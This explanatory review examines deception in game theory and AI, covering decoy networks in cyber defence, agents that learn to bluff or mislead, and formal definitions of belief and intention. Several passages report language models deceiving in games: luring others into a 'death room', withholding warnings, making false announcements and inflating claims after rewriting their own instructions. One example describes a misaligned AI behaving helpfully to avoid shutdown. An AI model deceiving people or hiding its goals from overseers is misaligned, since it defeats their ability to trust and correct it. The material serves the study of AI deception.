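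The evidence that decoys work overall is stronger than the evidence for any single result. The 2021 analysis compares the groups on many measures and leaves out most of the comparisons that showed no significant difference, so some of the smaller effects may be due to chance. The participants also had little to lose if they were detected, so they may have been less careful than real intruders.

### How the models compare with the evidence

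The models assume that attackers treat decoys as real machines, and the experiment supports this. It also gives some support to the assumption that a false belief can survive evidence against it. Participants who had decoys but no warning received nearly three times as many failure messages as any other group. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suggest that these participants kept repeating attacks that could never work, and blamed themselves or their tools. An attacker who updated beliefs by Bayes' rule would have become suspicious sooner. But these messages came from only 16 people, and the difference was not statistically significant, so a few persistent participants may explain it.

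The Tularosa experiment contradicts the idea that deception needs a naive attacker. In the example with the database server and the file server, a suspicion of one in six was enough to defeat the deception, but that attacker knew which machine to suspect. The Tularosa participants received a warning that didn't identify any particular machine to avoid. They were closer to Schlenker and colleagues' informed attacker, although they knew much less about the defender's methods.

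A warning may work even without decoys, which is harder to explain. On a network without decoys, participants who got a warning reported an average of 4.8 successful attacks, compared with 8.4 for those who got none. The significance test that Ferguson-Walter and colleagues report for this measure compares networks with and without decoys, so the effect of the warning alone is less certain. If a warning alone could protect a network, every defender would post one, and attackers would learn to ignore it, like any other cheap talk. But the experiment lasted only a day, and participants had good reason to believe the warning because it came from the organisers. A warning from the defender might have much less effect.

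The participants' behaviour doesn't fit Gould and Vamvoudakis's result that a cautious attacker acts just like a trusting one, because those who expected deception went looking for it. The model doesn't allow for this, since its attacker moves once and can't investigate first.

The participants also reacted differently from one another. Among those who faced decoys without a warning, the variance in the amount of data sent was four times as high as in the group with neither decoys nor a warning. Some became slower and more careful, and others became careless, perhaps out of frustration. Such differences would make it hard for a defender to gain from a lie that depends on predicting the attacker's response. In Schlenker and colleagues' model, attackers compare average payoffs, but real attackers may not. *An Exploratory Study of a Masking Strategy of Cyberdeception* found that people tended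 to prefer guaranteed outcomes to risky ones. Such an attacker might choose a machine that is surely worth 4 over one with an even chance of being worth 10 or nothing, and a defender could exploit this by mixing worthless machines with its most valuable ones.

The defender in Kulkarni and Fu's model wins as soon as the attacker touches a decoy. By that standard, the average participant facing decoys lost within the first 21 minutes. But an early alarm protects the real machines only if someone acts on it in time, and the experiment had no human defenders to do so, so the participants carried on for the rest of the day.

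## Do learning agents start to deceive without being told to?

In the experiments on decoys, people planned the deception in advance. A learning agent could also learn to deceive by trial and error, if misleading others helps it do better. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes Solly, a program that learned the bidding game Liar's Poker by playing against itself. Solly learned to make bids that misrepresent its hand, because good play in Liar's Poker requires bluffing, as in Kuhn's poker game.

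Few experiments are this clear. In some, the designers reward the agent for misleading others. These experiments show that it can learn to deceive, but not that it would do so unprompted. In others, researchers count behaviour as deceptive even though it misleads nobody or doesn't benefit the agent. It also matters whether the agent learned its behaviour before or during the game. The theory of repeated games is about players who adapt to each other as they play, but a language model may start a game with habits from its training and not change them as it plays.

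### A reward for changing beliefs

*Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) introduced a method that rewards deception directly. Its game, Rescue the General, has six soldiers on a map. Four blue soldiers know where a general is and try to drag the general to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. One red soldier has to find and shoot the general. One green soldier earns points only by harvesting trees. Only the red soldier can see which team the others belong to. The soldiers can't talk, so the blue soldiers have to judge whom to trust from movements and shots.

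The method, *Bayesian belief manipulation*, gives red a bonus for actions that make other soldiers less likely to think it is red. Let $\pi_z(a)$ be the probability that a soldier on team $z$ would take action $a$ in the current situation, and $P(z)$ the watcher's belief that this soldier is on team $z$. By Bayes' rule, the action multiplies the watcher's belief in "red" by

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{red}}(a)}{\sum_z P(z)\,\pi_z(a)}, \qquad \text{and the bonus is } -\log\rho$$

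Suppose a blue soldier is watching the red one. Of the five other soldiers, one is red, one is green and three are blue, so the watcher starts by assigning a 20% probability to the soldier being red. The bonus is calculated below with invented probabilities for two actions.

| Red's action | Chance that red, green or blue would do this | Belief in "red" afterwards | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| shoots | 0.5, 0.05, 0.05 | 71% | −1.27 |
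| walks to a tree | 0.1, 0.5, 0.1 | 11% | +0.59 |

Red has to estimate all this from the watcher's point of view. A shot towards the general gives red away only if the watcher knows that red can see the general. So during training, a separate neural network learns to predict what the other soldiers believe about red.

Aitchison and colleagues trained four groups of agents with the bonus for red and four without it. The bonus made up about a quarter of red's reward.

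| | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability that blue gave to a soldier's true team | 0.707 | 0.617 |
| Red's average score | −8.71 | −7.21 |

Red gets 10 points for a win and −10 for a loss, so it still lost most of its games. If no game ran out of time, Red won about 14% of them with the bonus and 6% without it.

Blue's guesses about a deceptive red scored worse than the 0.659 it would have got by ignoring the soldiers' behaviour and going only by the size of each team. If that difference is real, red's behaviour misled blue rather than just giving it little information. But the margin of error is ±0.08, so the difference may be due to chance.

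Without the bonus, red didn't learn to deceive. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that deception is either less useful to red than they expected or hard to learn. Red scored higher with the bonus, so deception seems to have helped slightly once red had learned it. This suggests that the difficulty of learning it is at least part of the explanation.

The green soldier, however, became deceptive without any bonus. Aitchison and colleagues suspect it was reacting to red. Once red pretended to be green, blue became hostile to green soldiers, and green had to hide its team to survive. All the soldiers were learning from each other's behaviour throughout training, so this is the kind of adaptation the theory describes.

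### A robber with a secret exit

In *Learning Deceptive Strategies in Adversarial Settings*, Mareddy and Maity (2025) trained two agents together, a robber and a police officer. The robber walks across a grid to one of several exits. The officer sees every step but not which exit the robber has chosen, and after each step sends one unit of reinforcements to an exit. The robber's goal is to meet as few units as possible at its exit. A detour towards another exit may draw units there, but it also gives the officer time to send more.

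Mareddy and Maity shaped the rewards to encourage deception. Throughout its walk, the robber loses points for recent reinforcements at its true exit, and it loses more the longer it takes. This reward mostly restates the robber's aim in the game and doesn't refer to the officer's beliefs, but it gives feedback at every step, which makes a useful detour easier to discover. The officer's reward is more of a problem. When the robber has moved closer to only one exit, the officer gains by sending the unit there, whether or not it is the true exit. An officer that learns to follow the robber's every step is easy to mislead.

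The main measure is the share of reinforcements that went to the wrong exits. With two exits and a trained officer, the trained robber drew 28.57% of reinforcements to the wrong exit, the same as a robber that took the shortest path. The two also tied with four exits, at 64.29%, and nearly tied when the exits changed from game to game, at about 60%. A robber that wandered at random did better than both, with 76% and 86%. The measure therefore can't distinguish deception from being hard to follow.

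The trained robber did have an advantage in some grids with obstacles, but the others often ran into the obstacles there. When Mareddy and Maity removed the shaped rewards in a separate test, the share of misdirected units rose from 28.6% to 46.6%. They take this as evidence that shaping is essential for learning deception, but the increase fits better with shaping having helped the officer. The experiment shows two agents learning against each other, but it gives little evidence that the robber learned to deceive.

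### Keeping quiet about the death room

Language models can deceive in words and can play a new game without special training. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) tested eight leading models in a game with four agents and four rooms. Three rooms contain food and one is the "death room". An agent gets 2 points if it is alone in a food room, 1 if it shares the room with one other agent, and 0 if it shares with more. It loses 1 point if it enters the death room or fails to choose a room.

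The agents have 35 seconds to talk and another 35 in which they can also choose rooms. Only one of them, the informed agent, knows which room is the death room, and the others don't know that anybody does. The instructions tell every agent to maximise its score and don't mention deception.

If the agents take one room each, an informed agent that keeps quiet can claim a food room and get 2 points. If it warns the others and they believe it, four agents have to fit into three rooms. Two of them will get 2 points and two will get 1, for an average of 1.5. Honesty therefore lowers the informed agent's score by half a point on average, unless it reserves a room for itself, but raises the group's total from 5 to 6.

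Casey and colleagues ran 392 games, and each model was the informed agent in 49 of them. Three other language models labelled the messages, and fixed rules turned the labels into eight categories.

| Category | What the informed agent did | Games |
|---|---|---|
| *Honest* | | |
| Disclosed | named the death room | 43 |
| Hinted | called the room risky | 24 |
| Redirected | steered others away without giving a reason | 13 |
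| *Deceptive* | | |
| Lured | proposed the death room to another agent | 159 |
| Withheld | kept silent, or supported a plan that sent someone there | 122 |
| Bluffed | offered to take the death room, then went elsewhere | 3 |
| Misled | lied about a room or about its own knowledge | 1 |
| *Mixed* | behaved both honestly and deceptively | 27 |

In one game, Claude Opus 5 claimed a safe room and proposed that the other players each take one of the remaining rooms. It wrote in its private notes that whoever took the death room would die, "but that's not my problem".

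The models differed enormously.

| Informed agent | Share of games with deception |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 | 100% each |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% |
| GLM-5.2 | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6% |

The overall rate of 73% depends on a broad definition of deception. Without the "withheld" games it would be 42%, and outright lies were very rare. Sobel's definition would also count silence as deceptive, but only if a warning would have brought the others closer to the truth.

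Warnings often failed to keep uninformed agents out of the death room. At least one entered it in 81% of the games in which the informed agent named it, compared with 95% of the other games. About half of the agents that received an honest warning voiced doubts about it, and 44% of those agents entered the death room, compared with 21% of the rest. Their doubts were reasonable, because an agent that wants a food room to itself has a motive to call that room deadly. The informed agent got a food room to itself in 91% of all games, and being honest made little difference to this because the others often didn't believe it.

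Casey and colleagues then told all the agents that one of them knew the death room, without saying which one. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, including from 90% to zero in GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 still deceived often, and lies rose from 1 game to 42. In most of these lies, the informed agent denied knowing anything. The other agents also trusted honest warnings much more. Someone entered the death room in only one of the 229 honest games, compared with 88% before.

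A smaller experiment measured how many points an agent loses by being honest when others believe what it says. Another model, Qwen3.6-27B, deceived in 86% of its 49 games and averaged 1.80 points. Casey and colleagues then made it more honest. Adjusting its internal activity while it played reduced deception to zero and its average score to 1.27, while training it further reduced them to 6% and 1.37. The drops of 0.53 and 0.43 points are close to the half point expected from the payoffs, but the other agents were also quicker than Qwen to claim rooms, which may have contributed.

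None of these models learned to deceive by playing Four Bridges, because they kept no memory of earlier games. They either acquired the habit in training or worked out from the instructions that silence would raise their score. The instructions made this inference fairly easy, since they described the location of the death room as private knowledge and told the agent to maximise its score. Four Bridges is therefore evidence about how a sender behaves in a single signalling game, and doesn't test theories of deception on agents that learn. It also shows that payoffs alone don't reliably predict what a language model will do, since the same payoffs produced rates from 6% to 100%.

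### Vague impostors

*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) studies a text version of the party game Among Us. Most players are crewmates, who have to complete tasks. The others are impostors, who secretly kill crewmates and win once they match the surviving crew in number. When somebody finds a body, the players discuss who did it and vote on whom to eject. Milkowski and Weninger ran 100 games for each of 11 combinations of crewmate and impostor numbers, for a total of 1,100 games with four to eight players each. Llama 3.2, a model from 2024, played every part.

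Another language model, Gemini, sorted the deceptive statements by type. It labelled 91.2% of them as equivocation (vague or evasive language), 2.2% as false statements and 0.7% as concealment, and it couldn't classify the rest. None of these types predicted who won.

Much of this may not have been deception. Equivocation was also the most common label for crewmates, who had no role to hide. In a typical example, a player says it was near the storage room but didn't really see what happened, which may be true. Games with more ejections contained more equivocation, which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to suspicion. But these games probably also had more meetings, and therefore more talk of every kind.

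The agents kept notes during a game but started each new game without them. An impostor could therefore adapt to the current discussion but couldn't learn over many games which stories worked. Vague language failed to win games, but this is little evidence of what a more capable model, or an impostor that learned across games, would do.

### What agents learn from earlier rounds

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let language models learn over ten rounds. In each round, five agents made private plans, announced what they would do and then acted. Afterwards they saw everyone's actions and rated how much they trusted each other. These ratings became part of their instructions for the next round. Each combination of models and game had 20 trials.

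| Model and game | False announcements in the first round | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, splitting a restaurant bill | 100% | 6% in round 2, then 12–28% |
| GPT-5.2, contributing to a shared fund | 97–100% | 1% in round 9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, going to a bar that may be crowded | 95–100% | 95–100% |
| GPT-5.2, waiting for a volunteer | 10% | 33–38% from round 5 |

Experience made the agents more honest in several cases and more deceptive only in the last. Even in that case, GPT-5.2 had planned only 4.5% of its broken announcements in advance, so it seems to have changed its mind after making most of them.

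False announcements aren't always deceptive. In the restaurant game, each agent does better by ordering an expensive meal whatever the others order, but everyone does better if all order cheap ones. Groups of Llama agents announced expensive meals and then ordered cheap ones, earning 2.99 each instead of the equilibrium payoff of 2. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, count a false message as deception only if it benefits the sender, and it is hard to see how the Llama agents' messages benefited them. Groups of GPT-5.2 agents announced cheap meals and ordered expensive ones, but they barely trusted each other and earned exactly 2. Their messages resembled babbling in cheap talk theory, where messages carry no information and receivers ignore them.

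Agents that change their plans can also look like liars. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), language models competing for resources had to state their plans for the next turn. Even without permission to lie, they did something else 44% of the time, but this figure includes cases where agents threatened an attack and then didn't carry it out. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) warns that it is often unclear whether a test environment produces strategic deception.

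In the restaurant game, a single Llama agent playing with four Claude agents earned 0.02 a round while the Claude agents earned 2.62, and the gap lasted all ten rounds. Shi and colleagues attribute this to Llama treating announcements as commitments. But trust alone can't explain the gap, because a self-interested agent would order the expensive meal even if it believed everyone else would order a cheap one. Llama was also willing to cooperate, and it remained so despite the evidence from ten rounds of play.

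*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that agents learn to deceive because it helps them win. Language models competed for contracts in 50 scenarios by describing their abilities to a client that couldn't check them. Each agent reviewed the session afterward and rewrote its own instructions. After these rewrites, all six models won more often and made false claims in a larger share of their turns, even when the original instructions didn't mention deception. GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns with false claims rose from 64% to 78%.

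The agents had not started out honest, so learning strengthened a habit they already had from training. It is also uncertain how much the extra deception contributed to their success. When Ying and colleagues told the agents to look for honest strategies, Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract while making false claims in only about 40% of its turns, although it made more such claims in total. Each agent revised its instructions only once, so the results can't show whether deception would keep growing or whether clients who also learned would stop believing the bids.

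## What is lost when a model leaves out what agents know?

When a language model announces one action and takes another, it may have planned the lie or changed its plan afterwards, and we can't tell which from its moves alone. *Deception Analysis with Artificial Intelligence* (Sarkadi, 2024) identifies a similar gap in most game-theoretic work on deception. Sarkadi grants that payoff-based models can be used to find a deceiver's best strategy, and the equilibria when several agents are involved. But these models don't explicitly represent how the agents' knowledge changes, and only imply it through their strategies. In Sarkadi's view, this makes the models simpler and more efficient in well-defined situations, but less general.

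Sarkadi defines deception as an intentional process in which the deceiver makes the target believe something the deceiver thinks is false, in order to achieve some further goal. This definition involves the deceiver's belief, the target's belief, an intention and a goal, but a payoff table directly contains only the goal.

### Three players who make the same moves

In Deng and colleagues' game, the deceiver earned 178 points by playing Top for 100 rounds and then Bottom for another 100. Three different players could make exactly these moves. The first is the deceiver, who knows how the target learns. The second intends to play Top throughout but gets tired of earning nothing and switches to Bottom after round 100. The third follows a timetable that switches to Bottom after 100 rounds, and doesn't know that anyone is learning from its moves.

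| | If asked in round 50 what it will play later | If the game had lasted only 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiver | hides its plan | switches to Bottom after round 50 |
| Honest player who changes plans | sincerely answers "Top" | plays Top throughout |
| Player with a timetable | shows the timetable | plays Top throughout |

The target's losses, its regret and the other player's gain over the Stackelberg value are the same in all three cases, but only the first case is deception by Sarkadi's definition.

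Game theory can model the difference. A model of a player who maximises its payoff against a known learning rule correctly predicts that the deceiver would switch earlier in a shorter game. But a theorist who uses that model has already assumed that the player is the deceiver, even though the 200 moves are equally good evidence that it is either of the other two.

### The case for simple models

Many of these models do represent what agents know in a compressed form. A fictitious player's tally, the price-testing firm's inferred slope and the perceptual games in a hypergame all represent beliefs, and the fictitious player updates its tally every round.

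Sarkadi's charge is too broad as worded, because some models on Sarkadi's own list do represent an agent's beliefs. In Nguyen and colleagues' model, the defender assigns a probability to each type of attacker and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every strike. Signalling games use the same rule for the receiver, but *Dynamic Bayesian Games for Adversarial and Defensive Cyber Deception* (2018) notes that the receiver can't apply it directly if the game is played only once, because it sees the message but not the strategy behind it. This supports Sarkadi, since the rule is then only a condition on the equilibrium and doesn't describe how the receiver reasons.

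In the more recent *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026), a learning agent calculates how its actions will change its opponent's beliefs over several steps and adjusts its behaviour accordingly. Unlike the soldiers who received a bonus for hiding their team, this agent gets no separate reward for deception. Its payoff determines whether it does better to encourage cooperation, conceal something or confuse the opponent.

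A compressed belief is enough to calculate how much a deceiver can gain from a target with a known learning rule. Adding an account of the deceiver's intentions to Deng and colleagues' game wouldn't change any of the 178 points. But the compression makes other questions harder to answer, including questions about intent.

A model that leaves out what agents know can also lose suspicion. A Guesser that uses fictitious play in matching pennies can lose a thousand rounds in a row and still make the same calculation before the next one, because it tallies the opponent's past moves without considering that the opponent may be misleading it. A Bayesian defender can become suspicious, but only of the types of attacker it considered in advance.

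Simple models also tend to merge lying with concealment. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, acknowledge that their games don't represent beliefs explicitly, so they have to infer them from behaviour. They define an *incentive to deceive* without mentioning belief or intention. Roughly, a player has such an incentive about some fact if three things hold at an equilibrium:

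1. The player has an incentive to influence the target's decision.
2. That incentive would disappear if the target could observe the fact.
3. The target would act differently if it could observe the fact.

In the main example, an AI system is equally likely to share a human's goals or not. The system gains 10 if the human leaves it running and loses 10 if the human shuts it down. It also gains 1 if its behaviour suits its real goals and loses 1 if it doesn't. A system that doesn't share the human's goals therefore gets 9 if it behaves helpfully and stays on, and −9 if it behaves as it likes and is shut down. So it behaves helpfully, and the human leaves it running, but would shut it down if its goals were visible.

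The definition covers false statements, omissions and blocking access to information that the deceiver doesn't have itself, as when someone keeps a door locked without knowing what is behind it. Ward and colleagues consider this breadth desirable where safety is critical, because it sets a high standard of truthfulness. But it puts the person who keeps the door locked in the same category as a liar.

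Finally, compressed beliefs don't transfer well to new settings. Suppose the target in Deng and colleagues' game later plays poker against the same opponent. Its record of the opponent's Top and Bottom moves would be useless there. A person in its place might have concluded that the opponent is devious, and would play poker with that in mind.

### Inferring beliefs and intentions from behaviour

*Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) puts belief and intention back into the model without examining the players' internal workings. A *structural causal game* is a diagram of a game, with nodes for chance events, decisions and payoffs, and arrows that show which nodes affect others and what each player sees before deciding. The diagram lets us ask what a player would have done if it had known something else, or if some effect had already been certain.

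In their main example, an army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It knows its own strength and can defend its position or retreat. An enemy sees what the army does and decides whether to attack. The enemy gets 1 for attacking a weak army or not attacking a strong one, and nothing otherwise. The army gets 2 if the enemy doesn't attack, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. In one Nash equilibrium, the army always defends, and the enemy attacks only if the army retreats.

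Does a weak army deceive the enemy by defending? Ward and colleagues define the ingredients as follows.

A player *believes* a statement if it acts as though it knew the statement was true, and would act differently if it knew the statement was false. The enemy never attacks at this equilibrium, just as if it knew the army was strong, but it would attack if it knew the army was weak. So the enemy believes that the army is strong, and this belief is false 10% of the time.

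A player intends to influence something if it made its decision because of that influence, so it would have decided differently if the effect had already been certain. The table gives a weak army's payoffs.

| | Enemy attacks an army that retreats | Enemy never attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak army retreats** | 1 | 3 |
| **Weak army defends** | 2 | 2 |

If the enemy were never going to attack, the weak army would retreat. It defends only to prevent an attack, so it intends to influence the enemy's decision.

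Player A deceives player B about a statement if A intends to bring about B's decision, B believes the statement, the statement is false, and A doesn't believe it. The weak army meets all these conditions.

Two more examples show what the definition excludes. A submarine honestly reports the position of a minefield, but noise garbles the message and a second submarine forms a false belief. The first submarine wanted to influence the second but not to mislead it, so this isn't deception. In the other example, a tennis umpire whose eyesight is 99% accurate calls a ball in when it was out. The umpire wanted the player to believe the call but also believed it, so this isn't deception either.

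The definition gives sensible results, but sometimes for odd reasons. The army defends whether it is strong or weak, so under a definition based on behaviour it has no belief about its own strength, even though it can see it. The enemy's "belief" is also less precise than its information. An enemy that reasons correctly knows there is a 10% chance that the army is weak, and attacking still isn't worthwhile. It would make the same choice, and so hold the same "belief", if the army were strong only 51% of the time. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that an all-or-nothing notion of belief may measure deception less precisely than one with degrees.

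*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) finds a more serious fault in the account of intention, which comes partly from earlier work by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner. On that account, an agent intends to bring about the best possible outcome of whatever it influences. The paper's counterexample is an algorithm that tries to get a user to watch something. The algorithm's best outcome is that the user falls asleep, which the algorithm can't influence. The older account implies that the algorithm intends the user to watch only in cases where the user falls asleep. The paper's replacement picks out the specific outcomes that gave the agent a reason to act as it did.

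The three players made the same moves, and definitions of this kind rightly focus on why each of them played Top. Determining why requires knowing what they would have done in other circumstances. Ward and colleagues list as a limitation that beliefs and intentions may not be identifiable from behaviour.

### Agents with explicit beliefs about each other

A programmer who builds the agents doesn't have to infer their beliefs. In *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019) built agents that store their beliefs as separate statements, including *nested beliefs* about what another agent believes. Psychologists call the ability to form nested beliefs *theory of mind*.

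Their deceiver is called Donald and their target Ivan. The original example uses abstract symbols, replaced here with a used car. Donald wants Ivan to conclude that the car is safe, but believes that it isn't and that nobody has serviced it. Donald also believes that Ivan reasons "if the car has been serviced, it is safe". Ivan asks whether the car has been serviced.

Donald simulates both possible answers. If the answer is "no" and Ivan believes it, Ivan won't conclude that the car is safe. If the answer is "yes" and Ivan believes it, Ivan will. Donald then estimates the chance that the lie will work:

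$$\text{chance of success} = \text{Ivan's trust} \times \text{Donald's skill at reading trust} \times \text{Donald's confidence in its model of Ivan}$$

With values of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8, the chance is about 0.26. A *cautious* Donald lies only if the chance is at least 0.75, and a *reckless* one if it is at least 0.25. A *credulous* Ivan believes an answer if its trust is at least 0.25, and a *sceptical* one only if its trust is at least 0.75. If Ivan doesn't believe an answer, it believes the opposite.

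| | Credulous Ivan | Sceptical Ivan |
|---|---|---|
| **Cautious Donald** says "no" (true) | believes it and isn't misled | believes the car has been serviced and concludes that it is safe |
| **Reckless Donald** says "yes" (false) | believes it and concludes that the car is safe | believes the car hasn't been serviced and isn't misled |

Ivan ends up with the same false belief in two of the four cases. In one, Donald lied. In the other, Donald had given up on deception and told the truth. Sarkadi and colleagues call this second case *unintended deception*. A model that recorded only the outcomes would treat the two cases alike, but this model also includes Donald's reasoning, which shows the difference. The agents' programming language can also represent the difference between believing that something is false and having no belief about it, which a model needs to separate lying from keeping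 somebody ignorant.

The sceptic's mistake, though, depends on a questionable rule. A real buyer who distrusted Donald would probably ignore the answer and take the car to a mechanic. Sarkadi and colleagues also don't model where the levels of trust, skill and confidence come from. Because the agents have desires but no payoffs, the model can't show how much a deceiver gains.

Donald could exploit Ivan's scepticism by deliberately telling the truth, but only if it could model how Ivan interprets its honesty. That requires a deeper level of nested modelling than these agents have.

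### Reasoning about another agent's reasoning

Interactive POMDPs combine nested beliefs with payoffs. An ordinary POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) describes a single agent that can't see the whole state of its surroundings. The agent assigns a probability to each possible state, updates these probabilities after every observation, and chooses actions for their long-run payoff. Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi introduced the interactive version in 2005. In it, the agent is also uncertain about other agents' types. Another agent's type includes its preferences and its beliefs, which may in turn be about the first agent.

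To stop this from going on forever, theorists give each agent a level, which *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) calls its *depth of mentalising*. The paper uses an *ultimatum game* repeated for 12 rounds. In each round, a sender receives 1 unit and offers the receiver a share of it in steps of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, they split the unit as proposed; otherwise, both get nothing.

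| Level | How it sees the other player | Example in the ultimatum game |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | as part of the surroundings | a sender who makes random offers, or one who starts low and offers more after a rejection |
| 0 | as a level −1 player | a receiver who works out which of these senders it is facing |
| 1 | as a level 0 player | a sender who works out what the receiver will conclude from each offer |

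After each action, a level $k$ player updates its belief about the other's type by Bayes' rule, but it considers only types at level $k-1$. This restriction makes a shallow reasoner vulnerable. A level 0 receiver considers only level −1 senders, so it gives a level 1 sender zero probability, and no evidence can raise that. The receiver can't add the level 1 sender to the types it considers. That sender's type includes a model of the receiver, so the receiver would need a model of its own reasoning inside that same reasoning. If it could reason about such a sender, it would be a level 2 player, and a level 3 sender could then fool it.

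### Pretending to be random

The level −1 senders in Alon and colleagues' simulations come in three types. One makes random offers. The other two try to keep as much as possible, and stop raising their offers when their own share falls to a threshold, which is 0.1 for one type and 0.5 for the other. The receiver rejects a threshold sender's low offers until the sender stops improving them. Rejecting a random sender's offer has no effect on the next one, so the receiver does best to accept any offer from that type.

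A level 1 sender therefore pretends to be random. It opens with a fairly generous offer and then cuts its offers sharply. In Alon and colleagues' formulas, a threshold sender opens with 0.5 only about 1% of the time, while a random sender does so 9% of the time. If the receiver initially considered the three types equally likely, it gives the random type a probability of about 80% after seeing an opening offer of 0.5. The low offers that follow can't rule this type out, because a random sender is equally likely to make any series of offers.

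Throughout all 12 rounds, the receiver believed that the sender was random. On average, the sender kept 40% more than the receiver expected when its threshold was 0.1, and 70% more when it was 0.5.

*Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, mentions a similar trick in shopping. A buyer who knows the seller is watching pretends to want one item so that the seller lowers the price of the item the buyer really wants.

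In the 2026 version, deception must meet four conditions. The deceiver expects its policy to earn at least as much as any other. The target considers some false type at least as likely as the true one. This belief makes the target choose worse than it would with deeper reasoning. And the deceiver reasons at a deeper level than the target. The definition now includes beliefs explicitly, but it still largely uses payoff maximisation in place of intention. Alon and colleagues also count it as deception when a level 0 receiver rejects offers to make a level −1 sender raise them. That is a stretch, because such a sender has no model of the receiver that could be false.

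### Noticing that something is wrong

A receiver that can't understand a level 1 sender can still notice that the sender's behaviour doesn't fit any type on its list. Alon and colleagues compare the sender to a parasite that enters an ant colony disguised as an ant. The guards may not see through the disguise, but they can notice that the newcomer eats and doesn't work.

Their *ℵ-mechanism* makes two checks on every type on the list after each round:

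1. **Are the actions typical of this type?** The receiver simulates 200 series of offers from the type and compresses each of them with gzip, an ordinary program for shrinking files. Repetitive series shrink more than varied ones. If the real series shrinks much more or much less than the simulated ones, it fails.
2. **Is the payoff typical of this type?** The receiver simulates how much it would have earned from the type by now. If its real total is unusually low or high, the type fails.

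The receiver permanently rules out any type that fails either check. When no type is left, it concludes it is facing an agent its model doesn't include, and stops acting on its beliefs. In the ultimatum game, it rejects every remaining offer, so both players get nothing for the rest of the game. Game theorists call this kind of permanent punishment a *grim trigger*.

This threat works because a level 1 sender is sophisticated enough to simulate the receiver, including both checks, so it knows what will set off the alarm and what will follow. The punishment is part of the receiver's program, so the receiver can't decide to be lenient later. This makes the threat credible even though carrying it out hurts the receiver too.

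To avoid the alarm, the sender has to imitate a random sender more closely, which lowers its payoff. After six rounds, a truly random sender has offered 3 units on average, while a sender who offered 0.1 each time would have offered only 0.6. If the payoff check cuts off the lowest and highest 10% of simulated totals, the sender must have offered about 2 units by then, assuming the receiver accepted everything. The other check stops the sender from making the same offer over and over.

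### How well the alarm works

In the ultimatum game, the alarm narrowed the gap between the players. With one combination of settings, the ratio of the sender's total to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. The sender with the low threshold still posed as random, but it varied its offers and paid more. It set off the alarm once keeping up this pretence would have meant making offers that didn't benefit it. With a stricter check on its actions, this happened after six rounds.

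A smaller gap doesn't always mean the receiver is better off. Alon and colleagues compare the receiver's average payoff per round with the 0.1 a deceived receiver gets.

| Sender | Receiver's average payoff per round with the alarm |
|---|---|
| deceiver with the low threshold | above 0.1 with most settings, and about 0.2 with the best |
| deceiver with the high threshold | above 0.1 only with the most lenient settings |
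| truly random | about 0.4 with lenient settings (0.5 expected without the alarm), and far less with strict ones |

Against the high threshold, the alarm usually goes off early and both players lose. Alon and colleagues see this as deterrence, since a sender who foresees the punishment has a reason to avoid such a receiver. But the sender in the simulation can't leave, so punishing hurts the receiver without getting it a better partner.

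The last row shows the harm from false alarms. With the most lenient settings, the receiver wrongly punished a random sender in somewhat less than half of the games. With the strictest, it did so almost every time. This is hard to avoid with this design, because the receiver repeats its payoff check every round and never reinstates a type it has rejected. A check that cuts off 10% at each end rejects a random sender 20% of the time in any given round, and one that cuts off 30% rejects it 60% of the time. On these figures, the alarm raises the receiver's payoff by at most about 0.1 a round against a deceiver and lowers it by at least about 0.1 against a random sender. It therefore raises the receiver's average payoff only if deceivers are at least about as common as random senders.

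### Deceiving the deceiver

In Alon and colleagues' other test, two players play a zero-sum game for 12 rounds, all under one of two payoff tables chosen at random. The players see each other's moves but learn their payoffs only at the end. The numbers are the row player's payoffs.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Game 1: Top** | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **Game 1: Bottom** | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| **Game 2: Top** | 0 | 4 | −2 |
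| **Game 2: Bottom** | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The row player may know which game it is in, but the column player never does. A level −1 row player that knows the game assumes that the column player picks at random. In game 1, Top is then worth 2 on average and Bottom 2/3, so the row player plays Top. In game 2, it plays Bottom. Its choice reveals which game it is in, and a level 0 column player uses this to hold the row player's payoff to zero.

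The next table shows what happens in game 1 at deeper levels.

| Row player | Column player | Play in game 1 | Row player's payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| level −1 | level 0 | Top gives the game away, and the column player answers with Middle | 0 |
| level 1 | level 0 | Bottom suggests game 2, so the column player picks Left | 4 |
| level 1 | level 2 | the column player sees through Bottom and picks Right | −2 |
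| level 1 with the alarm | level 2 | the row player notices that Right doesn't fit, and changes to Top; the column player changes to Middle | 0 after the change |

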